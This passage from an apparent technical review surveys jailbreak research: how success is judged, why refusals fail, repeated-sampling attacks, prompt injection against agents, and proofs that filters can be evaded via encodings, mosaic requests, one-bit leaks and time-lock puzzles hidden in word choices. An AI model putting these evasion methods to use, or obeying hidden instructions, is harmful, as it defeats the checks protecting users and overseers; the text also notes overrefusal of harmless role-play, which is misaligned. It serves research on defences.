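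The method used to judge answers can matter even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B with 50 harmful requests, and scored the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. A trained classifier gives each answer a risk score. A language-model judge decides whether the answer is a refusal and gives it separate ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. Under the published scoring rules, an answer succeeds if it isn't a refusal and the two ratings add up to more than 6.

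| Attack, average over three models | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training text | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional framing | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Rewriting by another language model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first under two of the three judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's answers to translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such answers contain no refusal phrase but give no help with the request.

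The tests above had no human labels for the full set of answers, so they couldn't show how often each judge was wrong. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) compared two other automatic judges with human opinion. On the same set of answers from a small model, one judge flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the other flagged 0.3%. In a blind audit, human reviewers agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's, so most of the answers that the first judge counted as successful jailbreaks were harmless text.

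Unequal numbers of attempts can also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed the fictional framing one answer per request and allowed up to 25 for a method that repeatedly rephrases the request. The rephrasing method was 32 percentage points ahead. When they allowed each method at most five answers, the rephrasing method was 50 points behind. They had also reduced the number of separate searches it could run, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

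### Two explanations for failed refusals

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for jailbreaks that researchers still use. One, which they call competing objectives, is that training rewards a model for following instructions and continuing text plausibly as well as for refusing harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. For example, a prompt can ask the model to begin its answer with words that a refusal would be unlikely to follow.

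The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety fine-tuning does. A model may therefore understand a request in a form that its refusal training never included, such as an encoding.

To test whether competing objectives explain why jailbreaks work, Wei and colleagues changed one element of an attack at a time. Asking GPT-4 to begin with a compliant opening worked on 7 of the 32 requests, but asking it to begin with a neutral greeting worked on only 2. Telling it to avoid the usual wording of refusals worked on 8, and the reversed instruction worked on none. The numbers are small, but these comparisons are better evidence than a list of successful jailbreaks because each isolates an element that should matter if the explanation is correct.

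Encoded requests provide evidence for mismatched generalisation. One such attack succeeded on 34% of requests with GPT-4 and 38% with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, it succeeded on 3%, and 91% of the answers were unclear. The attack mostly failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because the model couldn't decode the requests.

Combinations of simple attacks worked best. The strongest succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4, which had answered only one of them without an attack. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude v1.3.

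Both explanations have held up reasonably well. Qi and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, which helps explain why control over the opening is so effective. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims to confirm mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model can resist individually. However, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the two explanations as a hypothesis and describes the causes of particular failures as "insufficiently understood". It is easy to fit almost any successful jailbreak to one explanation or the other afterwards, but neither predicts which attack will work on which model.

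Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models and more data alone would not solve the problem, because the conflict between objectives is part of the training method and a more capable model can respond to more forms of request, which its safety training then has to cover. They doubted that training against known attacks would be enough either. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in their tests, including some that worked well on GPT-4, and there was evidence that Anthropic had trained it to do so. But it also refused a harmless question presented in the same way, and other attacks still worked.

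### Repeated attempts

Wei and colleagues ran their main tests at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly deterministic. When a service samples its answers at random, repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success, as in the earlier calculation with 100 answers. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63%.

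Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers from Llama 2 7B for each of 50 harmful requests, without using a jailbreak. With one answer per request, none succeeded under either keyword matching or the language-model judge. With 100 answers per request, the success rate was 100% under keyword matching and 50% under the language-model judge.

They conclude that training may only make harmful answers less likely. That is probably right, but the 50% figure is weak evidence for it. The test counts a request as broken if the judge flags even one of its 100 answers. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless answers at random would produce a rate of 50% even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic.

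In practice, success usually rises more slowly with the number of attempts than a constant chance per attempt would imply. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which introduced an attack that resubmits a request with random variations, fitted a power law to the results:

−log(ASR) = a·N^(−b)

Here ASR is the attack success rate after N attempts, and a and b are constants. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of requests after 100 attempts. With b = 0.5, the power law predicts 79% after 10,000 attempts. If every request had the same constant chance of success per attempt, the rate would be above 99.99%.

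The success rate rises more slowly because some requests are much harder to break than others. Suppose half of them have a 0.19% chance per attempt and the other half a 0.01% chance, so the average is still 0.1%. After 1,000 attempts, the attacker has broken 85% of the easier half but less than 10% of the harder half, or 47% overall instead of 63%. After 10,000 attempts, the overall rate is 82%, and nearly all the remaining requests are from the harder half.

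Success rates can vary even more across real requests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that some requests succeeded on nearly every draw, while a large share never succeeded in 100 draws. An attack with no successes still had a 95% upper limit of 3.6% on its success rate, so a small test with no successful attacks does not rule out later ones.

The attempts in the original study were also not fully independent. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), sampling ran in batches of 60 and stopped after a success or after 10,000 attempts. This makes the exact shape of the curve harder to estimate.

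Biroli challenges the power law itself with a model borrowed from the physics of glass, in which a particle stays in a trap until a random fluctuation carries it over a barrier. In this picture, a refusal is the trap, and an attempt succeeds with probability

p = e^(−α − η/T)

(or 1, if the formula gives more). The barrier α is fixed for each request, η changes with each random variation of the request, and T is the temperature. Five numbers describe how α and η vary and relate to each other across requests. Averaging over the variations gives each request an overall barrier E. The share of requests not yet jailbroken after N attempts is the average of exp(−N·e^(−E)) across requests. Requests that are easy to jailbreak drop out first, as in the example with two halves.

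Under a power law, the exponent would stay constant as the number of attempts, N, grows. In Biroli's data, it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. A developer who extrapolated a fixed power law from a short test would therefore overestimate how many requests the model would keep refusing over many attempts.

Biroli fitted the trap model to 100 variations per request and used it to predict results for up to 10,000. Under three ways of judging the answers, its predictions of the share of requests still unbroken were typically within a factor of about 1.2, while the power law's errors ranged from a factor of 1.4 to 20. Biroli attributes the curve's sudden fall near the end of such a test to the limited number of requests, since only the hardest one remains by then. Other researchers had interpreted the fall as a change in the underlying law.

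The model covers random variation, but not an attacker who learns from each refusal. Biroli tested open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on English requests from a single collection. Most experiments added noise to the embeddings, which requires white-box access, although a check that changed the typed characters instead supported the same structure. The fitted barriers also depend heavily on the judge, so a developer can't use them to estimate how many attempts a commercial model would withstand.

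### Abilities after a jailbreak

An answer can get past a refusal and still be wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much ability a model loses when someone jailbreaks it. Dangerous answers are hard to grade, so they made models refuse questions in biology and mathematics that have known answers. They did this with system prompts, with fine-tuning, or by rewording harmless sums to mention subjects such as bombs. The jailbreak tax is

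(accuracy without refusal training − accuracy after the jailbreak) / accuracy without refusal training

The tax counts only the answers in which the model did not refuse. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, for example, the tax is 25%.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the jailbreak tax (the share of normal accuracy lost) on school mathematics reached 91% with an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt. The model's accuracy was normally about 94%, but under this attack it solved only about 8% of the problems it attempted. Accuracy fell little when the attack put many example answers in the prompt or when fine-tuning removed the refusals. Refusal training had therefore left the ability in place, and the loss comes mainly from the attack itself. The tax was no smaller for Llama 3.1 405B than for the 8B and 70B versions.

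In May 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues reported a different pattern for stronger models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and asked the models questions from five biology and science tests. Most of the jailbreaks came from bug-bounty participants and government red-teamers who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for an answer and kept the best score. The average relative loss in score fell from 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, to 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its longest reasoning setting.

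Much of the difference between the models came from how well they could decode disguised questions. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and Opus 4.5 could read several that Haiku 4.5 could not. The loss also depended on the type of question, averaging 12.0% across the models on a test that mostly requires recall and 21.8% on the one that requires the most reasoning.

These results don't directly contradict those of Nikolić and colleagues, because the two studies used different attacks. The largest losses in the earlier work came from attacks that use another language model to rewrite the prompt. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and ciphers, which leave the question intact once the model decodes it. Their questions were also harmless, so they measured how well a model answers disguised questions, even when the disguise wouldn't get a harmful request past its refusals. Nikolić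 and colleagues required the jailbreak to overcome a refusal.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case should not assume that jailbroken models are much less capable. That seems sensible for questions with short answers, but longer tasks may be different. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average, even with a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. All the models came from one developer, and most of the jailbreaks could not get past Anthropic's current filters.

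### Agents under attack

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry out tasks. An attack on an agent can lead to harmful actions as well as harmful answers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models from eight developers. The models worked as agents in 44 simulated settings.

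The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model broke its rules at least once on each kind of behaviour in the competition. An automatic judge made the first decision on each attempt, and human experts settled appeals.

Indirect attacks, in which participants hid instructions in material that the agent read, such as a web page, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct messages. The competition covered leaks of private data and forbidden purchases as well as harmful text, so these overall rates don't measure refusal of harmful requests. For prohibited content, the category closest to such requests, the rates were 15.9% for indirect attacks and 4.8% for direct ones.

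The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. One attempt was enough to make a model break the rules for 20 to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts were enough for nearly all the behaviours on most models. These figures are much higher than 3.4% because the attacks had already worked at least once. They are a better guide to what an attacker can do with a collection of proven attacks than to how quickly someone could find a new one.

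A test that checks only an agent's final answer can miss harmful steps along the way, which matters if the agent can act before it answers. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, tested an attack on an agent's planning. The attack raised the share of unsafe plans from 26% to 91%, while the share of harmful final answers fell slightly, from 13.5% to 11.5%.

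### Progress across model generations

The same work by Mia and colleagues is a "systematisation of knowledge", a review that classifies earlier research and tests some of it under common conditions. It covers 116 attacks and 63 defences. In an agent with no added defence, Qwen3.5-4B gave harmful help on 3.7% of plain harmful requests and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2.5%. On a separate set of 50 requests, nine jailbreaks succeeded against the Llama model 34% of the time on average. One never worked and another worked on 76% of the requests, so the average understates how often an attacker who can choose the best method would succeed.

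Newer models are not consistently harder to jailbreak. The eight attacks succeeded an average of 10% of the time against Llama 2 7B (2023) and 23% against Qwen3 8B (2025), as scored by Nguyen and colleagues' language-model judge. The two models come from different developers, and the test did not measure false refusals, so some of Llama 2's resistance may reflect a greater tendency to refuse. In the agent competition, capability and resistance were only weakly linked. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and scored better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack.

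The large differences in cost that Timm and colleagues found between commercial models suggest that some developers have made more progress than others. However, a commercial service may combine trained refusal with filters, and testers can't tell from a failed attack which of them stopped it. To measure progress in training alone, testers would need to run the same attacks, with the same budget and judge, on successive models from one developer, with the filters switched off.

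### Expressive capacity or gaps in training

Each genuine jailbreak proves that an attacker can get a harmful answer with the access the test allowed. This evidence doesn't depend on the assumptions of the prompt-length or surjectivity theorems. A failed attack proves much less, because a different prompt or many more attempts might still succeed.

The successful attacks don't show that expressive capacity causes jailbreaks. All of these models can in principle write the harmful text, yet attack success rates vary widely. One Llama model resisted one attack every time and failed 76% of the time against another, with no change in its network or vocabulary. Its capacity makes the harmful answer possible but can't explain this difference, so we have to look at what the model learned.

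Biroli's comparison of a base model with its instruction-tuned version supports the same conclusion. The fitted barriers imply a typical success rate per attempt of about 49% for the base Qwen2.5-7B and 1.2% for the tuned version. The size of the gap is uncertain because these figures rely on the judge that human reviewers mostly disagreed with, and because Biroli adjusted the amount of noise for each model. But the two models have the same design, so training must account for most of any real difference in their resistance.

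Gaps in the training data explain some failures well, particularly those with encoded requests. Developers can train the model on examples of a known encoding so that it refuses them. They can't fix competing objectives as easily, because many jailbreaks consist of unusual instructions, and users want a model to follow unusual instructions. Claude v1.3 refused a harmless role-play question, which shows how a patch for one kind of attack can also block legitimate use.

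A model's abilities affect its vulnerability to jailbreaks in a way that the expressiveness theorems don't capture. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 both had a nonzero probability of answering an encoded request, but GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't decode one. When a new model learns to read another cipher, its developer has to extend refusal to that cipher too. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They apply this to filters as well, since a filter that can't decode a message can't recognise the request in it.

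## Proofs that filters can fail

Researchers have published proofs that output filters can fail. Filters seem a natural remedy for a model that can in principle produce anything, because they check the answer, whichever prompt produced it. But if an impossibility theorem counts against safety fine-tuning, similar theorems should count against filters, and they deserve the same scrutiny. Most of the proofs against filters depend on harmful content taking a form that the filter cannot recognise but the model or the user can.

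### Filters and undecidable questions

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines a filter as a function that passes a text unchanged if it is permitted and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text, such as a refusal. A rule about form, such as "contains no word from this list", is easy to check. Its main results concern rules about meaning, such as "gives no instructions for illegal activities".

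When the text is a computer program, its meaning is what the program does. Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program behaves in a given way, unless all programs do or none does. For example, a filter might have to block programs that erase the user's files. A program could run a calculation and erase the files only if the calculation ends. To classify such programs correctly, the filter would have to determine whether the calculation ends, which no algorithm can do for every calculation.

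Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. They cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice. The theorem also rules out only a filter that classifies every program correctly. A filter can still block every harmful program by blocking all those it cannot verify as safe, but it will then refuse some harmless programs too.

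Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, bases a broader claim on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that a finite set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a version that concerns the length of computer programs. The proof considers this statement about a forbidden prompt x:

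every program that prints x is longer than n bits

There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement "no program of n bits or fewer prints x" is true for some forbidden prompts x. Suppose a program searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a proof of this statement for some x, and then prints that x. The program needs only some fixed instructions and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits if n is a million. It would then be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a prompt that, according to the proof, no program that short can print. So a reliable checker can never find such a proof.

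Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy does not follow from the theorem. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, which a filter does not need to know. For example, infinitely many prompts break a policy that forbids the word "bomb", and for many of them no checker can prove how long the shortest program that prints the prompt is. A simple text search still catches them all. Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length uses the same statement and has the same gap. The paper's advice to keep looking for new adversarial prompts and update the policy when they turn up is sensible, but it does not depend on the theorem.

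### Encoded answers

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a theorem for texts of limited length, which concerns encodings that the user can reverse, such as ciphers. They argue that a harmful text is equally harmful in encoded form if the recipient can decode it. They assume that the model can apply any encoding the user describes and that the filter has no information about which encodings the user knows.

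Suppose a model can output only four texts, A, B, C and D, and only D is forbidden. The user may have told the model to swap A and D. The filter cannot distinguish a real A from an encoded D, so it has to block A. The user could instead have swapped D with B or C, so the filter has to block those too. The only consistent policies are therefore to forbid all four texts or none.

The argument works for any number of texts, but it sets an extreme standard. The filter must block everything that might be a coded message, including a weather report, because a user could have made it stand for a bomb recipe. But to make the report stand for a particular recipe, the user has to specify that recipe, and so must already have it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers usually don't know the output in advance. Such attackers would need an encoding that works on any text.

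General encodings are easier to defend against. A simple cipher turns an answer into visible gibberish, and a filter can refuse any text it cannot decode. This would block some legitimate requests, such as those for compressed data or unusual notation. The user also has to explain the encoding to the model, and a filter that checks the prompt and answer together, like the one in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, may detect that explanation. Glukhov and colleagues say their theorem does not cover such filters. They add that a user can describe the encoding as a program, and that working out what the program does may again be undecidable.

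### Harmful wholes from permitted parts

A user can also get harmful material in pieces. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. Many of its components have ordinary uses, so a user could ask for each one in a separate conversation and join them afterwards. A filter that checks each conversation separately would have no grounds to block any of these requests. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt attack, and it works against rules about form as well as rules about meaning.

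The attacker has to know how the parts fit together. At the extreme, they could ask for a forbidden text one letter at a time, but they would need to know the text already. A skilled programmer who lacks one difficult component is in a much better position. Glukhov and colleagues therefore say the risk has to be judged case by case. They also warn that a tool that receives a model's outputs, such as an email program, may combine harmless pieces into a harmful action without any skill from the user.

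A worst-case version of the attack needs only two permitted outputs, such as "yes" and "no". The attacker has the model work out a forbidden text internally and reveal one bit of it per conversation. At eight bits per character, a text of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 conversations. The strange requests would have to go unnoticed, and the model would have to follow the instructions exactly and arrive at the same text every time. Glukhov and colleagues doubted that GPT-4 could do this reliably, though they expected later models to manage it. In principle, only a filter that permits a single output prevents the leak.

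This attack fails if the provider also restricts what users can ask. Glukhov and colleagues describe a system that accepts only pre-approved inputs and returns only pre-approved outputs. The model then works like a lookup table, and the provider can check in advance that every combination is harmless. But the number of combinations grows quickly. 200 approved questions and 200 approved replies allow 40,000 exchanges and 6.4 × 10^13 sequences of three exchanges. Such a system might suit a bank's help page, but it can't do most of what people want from a language model.

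Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat misuse as a computer security problem rather than one that a better classifier will solve. They suggest measures such as monitoring users and controlling which users and data sources can reach which tools. Monitoring an account over time could reveal that someone is collecting a harmful answer in parts, although an attacker could spread the requests across several accounts.

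### Requests hidden behind a computation

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (July 2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues used cryptography to prove limits on filters that have less computing power than the model they protect. In 2026 they published a revised version with experiments, titled *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

The main tool in these proofs is the time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation. In the best-known design, the puzzle's maker multiplies two large prime numbers to get n and chooses a starting number r. The solver must square r, divide by n, keep the remainder, square that, and so on, t times. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the two primes must do all t steps one after another, so adding computers does not help.

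The maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Let n be 55, r be 2 and t be a million. After a million squarings, the solver gets 31. The maker knows that 55 is 5 × 11, so the maker can replace the exponent 2^1,000,000 with 16, its remainder after division by 4 × 10. Dividing 2^16 by 55 also leaves 31. Anyone can factor 55, so real puzzles use primes with hundreds of digits.

Ball and colleagues show how to hide such a puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. Their method uses a program that writes harmless prompts by choosing at random among the words that fit at each point. If two words fit equally well, one random bit decides between them. An attacker runs the same program but replaces the random bits with a disguised puzzle and a harmful request, which is encrypted so that the puzzle's solution unlocks it. These bits look random, so the prompt reads like any other. A model that knows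 the program can work backwards from the words to the bits, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and answer it.

For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a model and a way of writing adversarial prompts that defeat every input filter that runs much faster than the model. Such a filter cannot distinguish the adversarial prompts from the harmless ones, and it cannot block everything because the theorem covers only filters that accept harmless prompts with high probability. "Much faster" means that the filter runs for at most t^ε steps, for some ε below 1. If ε were one half, a puzzle of 10^12 steps would defeat any filter limited to a million steps.

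The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers generally believe they do, but nobody has proved it. A quantum computer could break the design above, though other designs might withstand one.

A filter that rejects unreadable text would not help here, because the adversarial prompt is readable. But hiding a message in the choice of words takes a lot of text. If the writer can choose among 16 equally good words at each point, each word carries four bits. If n and r are 2,048 bits each, the puzzle alone would need about 1,000 words.

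The more serious limitation is that Ball and colleagues built the model specifically for the proof. It examines every prompt for a hidden puzzle and obeys whatever it finds inside. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce this behaviour. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body, such as a regulator, may need a filter that works for every model, and a single counterexample rules that out. They also argue that weaknesses in cryptography often look artificial until someone exploits them. They cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts, which exploited a flaw that had seemed contrived.

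These replies are persuasive for someone who has to filter a model they do not trust. A developer filtering their own model has the narrower problem of whether the model can understand requests that the filter cannot. Wei and colleagues' experiments with encoded requests suggest that this happens, since GPT-4 could often read messages that a weaker model could not. The theorem explains why such a gap is dangerous but does not measure it for any real model and filter.

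The input-filter theorem also does not rule out output filters. The model in the proof decrypts the request and answers in plain text, so an output filter can still block the answer if it contains recognisable instructions for making a weapon.

### Answers whose harm is hard to judge

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, which see both the prompt and the answer and may run for longer than the model. They say that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem is about harm that is difficult to judge, such as a business plan that saves money by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients.

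The proof starts with any model M and constructs another model, M′, which hides a time-lock puzzle in the random choices behind its answers. The puzzle contains a harmful message. No efficient filter can distinguish the answers of M′ from those of M. The proof also constructs a measure of harm that solves the puzzle and rates the answer by the message inside. This measure represents the answer's effects in the world, so it can run for much longer than the filter.

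The proof therefore depends on a particular choice of model and definition of harm. It shows that some kinds of harm would be impossible to filter, but not that weapon instructions are one of them. If a novice can read and follow the instructions, a filter can probably read them too. The theorem is more relevant to advice whose consequences nobody can work out in advance, or to a user willing to unlock an answer with more computation than the filter uses.

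Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, restate this theorem in the form cryptographers use for security proofs. They require a system to be complete, meaning that when nobody is attacking it, it gives correct, useful and harmless results with at least a stated probability. They point out that M′ and the harm measure communicate through a covert channel that the filter cannot detect. They argue that this contradicts completeness, because M′ gives harmful answers even without an attack.

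The objection is sound for developers who have reason to trust how their model behaves in ordinary use, but it does not help an outside body that wants a filter because it lacks that trust. Completeness is also hard to confirm for M′, whose harmful answers look exactly like the harmless answers of M.

Villa and colleagues prove a positive theorem about pairing a generator, which proposes answers, with a filter, which accepts or rejects them. If the generator reliably meets one requirement, such as usefulness, and the filter reliably checks another, such as harmlessness, the pair meets both. The two parts have similar complexity, which they think may be unavoidable given Ball and colleagues' results. The theorem justifies designing and testing the parts separately, but it assumes that the filter is already secure against attack, and whether anyone can build such a filter is in dispute.

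### Filters that rewrite prompts

Some filters can change a prompt as well as block it. For example, a filter might paraphrase every prompt before the model sees it, which would destroy a message hidden in the exact choice of words. Ball and colleagues examine this defence through watermarking, which marks generated text by adjusting the random choices used to produce it. Only someone with the secret key can tell marked text from ordinary text.

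Suppose that a watermark survives every change the filter is allowed to make. An attacker can then write prompts that carry the mark, and a model built for the purpose can respond to the mark with harmful output. Because the filter cannot detect the mark, it can block these prompts only by also rejecting harmless prompts that look the same.

This result needs stronger assumptions than the one about time-lock puzzles. In its formal version, the attacker and the model share a secret key, so the model in effect helps the attacker. The watermark must also survive the particular rewriting the filter does. Ball and colleagues note that no current watermarking scheme withstands every kind of edit, so the theorem may not cover a filter that paraphrases freely.

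### A test with two real filters

For the 2026 version, Ball and colleagues tested two small filters: Meta's Llama Guard 2 (8 billion parameters) and Google's ShieldGemma (2 billion). They used 1,097 jailbreak prompts from a public collection and three language models that other developers had fine-tuned to answer harmful questions. Each filter checked the prompts, then the models' answers to the prompts it had let through. The last column of the table gives the product of the two rates.

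| Filter | Prompts that passed | Answers that then passed | Share that passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 34.4% | 59–67% | 20–23% |
| ShieldGemma | 79.5% | 83–90% | 66–71% |

The filters did poorly on prompts, especially ShieldGemma. The pass rates for answers are harder to interpret, because Ball and colleagues relied only on the filter itself to judge whether an answer was harmful. Some of the answers that passed may have been harmless or useless, and the filter would have been right to pass those, so the 20–23% and 66–71% are not attack success rates.

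Ball and colleagues say the results support the relevance of their theory, but the test does not isolate the cause the theory describes. Llama Guard 2 was larger than two of the three models it protected, and it still let a third of the prompts through. Its failures with those two models can't be due to the protected model being larger than the filter. A better test would keep the protected model fixed and vary the filter's computing power. In another experiment, encoding the prompts usually let more of them through, even though the filter also saw the decoded text.

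### A harm floor

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) claim in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that a filter allowed only a fixed number of queries to the model cannot reduce the rate of harmful answers below some level above zero, which they call a harm floor. They combine the limits of filters with the fact that preference training usually leaves every answer possible.

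They tested this on their own cybersecurity prompts and on unsafe prompts from a public dataset. Their simplest filter draws up to a set number of answers from the model and returns the one with the lowest keyword-based risk score. A separate rule, also based on keywords and phrases, classifies the returned answer as harmful or harmless. The table gives the share of returned answers classified as harmful.

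| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The improvement slows after 16 queries, which Dutt and colleagues interpret as a plateau. For Nemotron-3-Super, however, the rate still fell by a quarter between 16 and 64 queries. Two other kinds of filter gave similar results, and a filter with several layers of checks did not reduce the rate to zero either.

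Keywords are a weak basis for both the filter and the judge, because an answer that explains how to defend against an exploit may contain the same terms as one that explains how to carry it out. Dutt and colleagues found that some answers they counted as harmful got past the filter because they presented harmful material as education. No person checked the labels, so it is unclear how many of the remaining answers would have helped an attacker. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and do not regard the measured floors as definitive.

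How the filter works may also explain the floor. Suppose that 90% of a model's answers to some prompt count as harmful, and that the filter's score matches the judge's verdicts. A filter that picks the best of 64 answers would then return a harmful one only if all 64 were harmful, a probability of about 0.1%. A rate of 9% at 64 queries therefore suggests that on some prompts nearly every answer counts as harmful, or that the filter's score doesn't match the judge's verdicts. The filter could address the first problem by returning a stock refusal whenever even the best answer scores badly, but the second requires a more accurate score.

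The general proposition is false as Dutt and colleagues state it. It covers every filter that makes at most a given number of queries, including one that makes no queries and always refuses, and that filter's rate of harmful answers is zero. The proposition needs a condition on usefulness, for example that the filter must let through most harmless answers. It must also assume that harmful answers are hard to recognise, because a filter that can identify them all can block them without blocking harmless ones.

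One of the supporting theorems accounts for usefulness by comparing the filter with an ideal one that removes only harmful answers, so a filter that refuses everything does badly. Like Ball and colleagues' proofs, the theorem uses cryptography to construct a kind of harm that an efficient filter cannot detect. Another theorem gives a lower bound proportional to d/m, where d measures the complexity of the harmful set and m is the number of queries. At 64 queries this bound is 1/64 of its value at one query, and it keeps falling towards zero, so it gives no reason to expect a plateau. Dutt and colleagues provide only proof sketches for these results.

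### Filters with more computing power or more access

Ball and colleagues' theorem about time-lock puzzles does not apply to an input filter that can run for as long as the model, because such a filter could solve the puzzle and read the request. In the 2025 version, they ask why anyone with a filter that powerful would still use the untrusted model, and how the developer would make the filter itself safe. One answer is that a filter, unlike the model, only has to accept or reject, so developers can train it for that alone, and an attacker then has to deceive two systems. However, a filter that repeats all of the model's work could roughly double the computation behind each answer, which is a real obstacle.

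Ball and colleagues' theorem supports the claim that a filter much faster than the model will fail for some models. It does not establish their broader conclusion that the resources invested in safety "must match or exceed those invested in capability", because it compares running times on a single prompt, not how a company should divide its budget. A developer can also narrow the gap in computation between model and filter by limiting how much the model computes before a filter checks its work. If the model writes out a decoded request as part of its reasoning, even a small filter could read it.

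Ball and colleagues prove that if a model cooperates with an attacker and the two share a secret key, no efficient input filter can recognise the harmful prompts, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. A similar result holds if the model has a public key that the attacker can use. These results matter if someone has tampered with a model during training, but they are less relevant to a jailbreak of a model whose developer tried to make it refuse.

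Most of these proofs don't cover filters that read the model's internal states. Glukhov and colleagues leave such filters out and doubt that anyone could guarantee their reliability. Ball and colleagues assume that the filter has no access to the weights, and they argue that safety requires such access. An internal filter has an advantage over one that sees only the prompt because it can use the results of the model's own computation. When the model has decoded a hidden request, its internal states may represent the decoded meaning, and reading them takes very little computation. The experiments on refusal directions found signals of harmfulness in these states, even in some successful jailbreaks. But no one has proved that every decoded request leaves a readable signal, and an attacker who knows how the filter works may be able to find a prompt that suppresses the signal.

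## Filters under attack and in service

Developers need to know how much effort it takes to get past a real filter, how many harmless requests it blocks and what it costs to run. Anthropic has published detailed figures on all three for its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### From written rules to a score

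Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from what they call a constitution, a list of rules in plain English for what kinds of content to block or allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the filter should block advice on purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry.

A language model without refusal training then writes requests of both kinds and answers to them. The developers multiply these examples by translating and paraphrasing them, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also prompt a language model to invent new attacks, and add harmless text from contractors so that the filter learns what ordinary use looks like.

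They fine-tune two more language models on this material to serve as an input classifier and an output classifier. After each token of the answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. When the estimate passes a threshold, the program cuts the answer off.

Checking after every token gives the filter many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a harmless answer has 500 tokens and each one has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of pushing the score over the threshold. The program would then cut off about 0.5% of such answers. To allow for this, Sharma and colleagues train the output classifier on a mixture of two scores:

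p_t = (1 − ω)·s_t + ω·max(s_1, ..., s_t)

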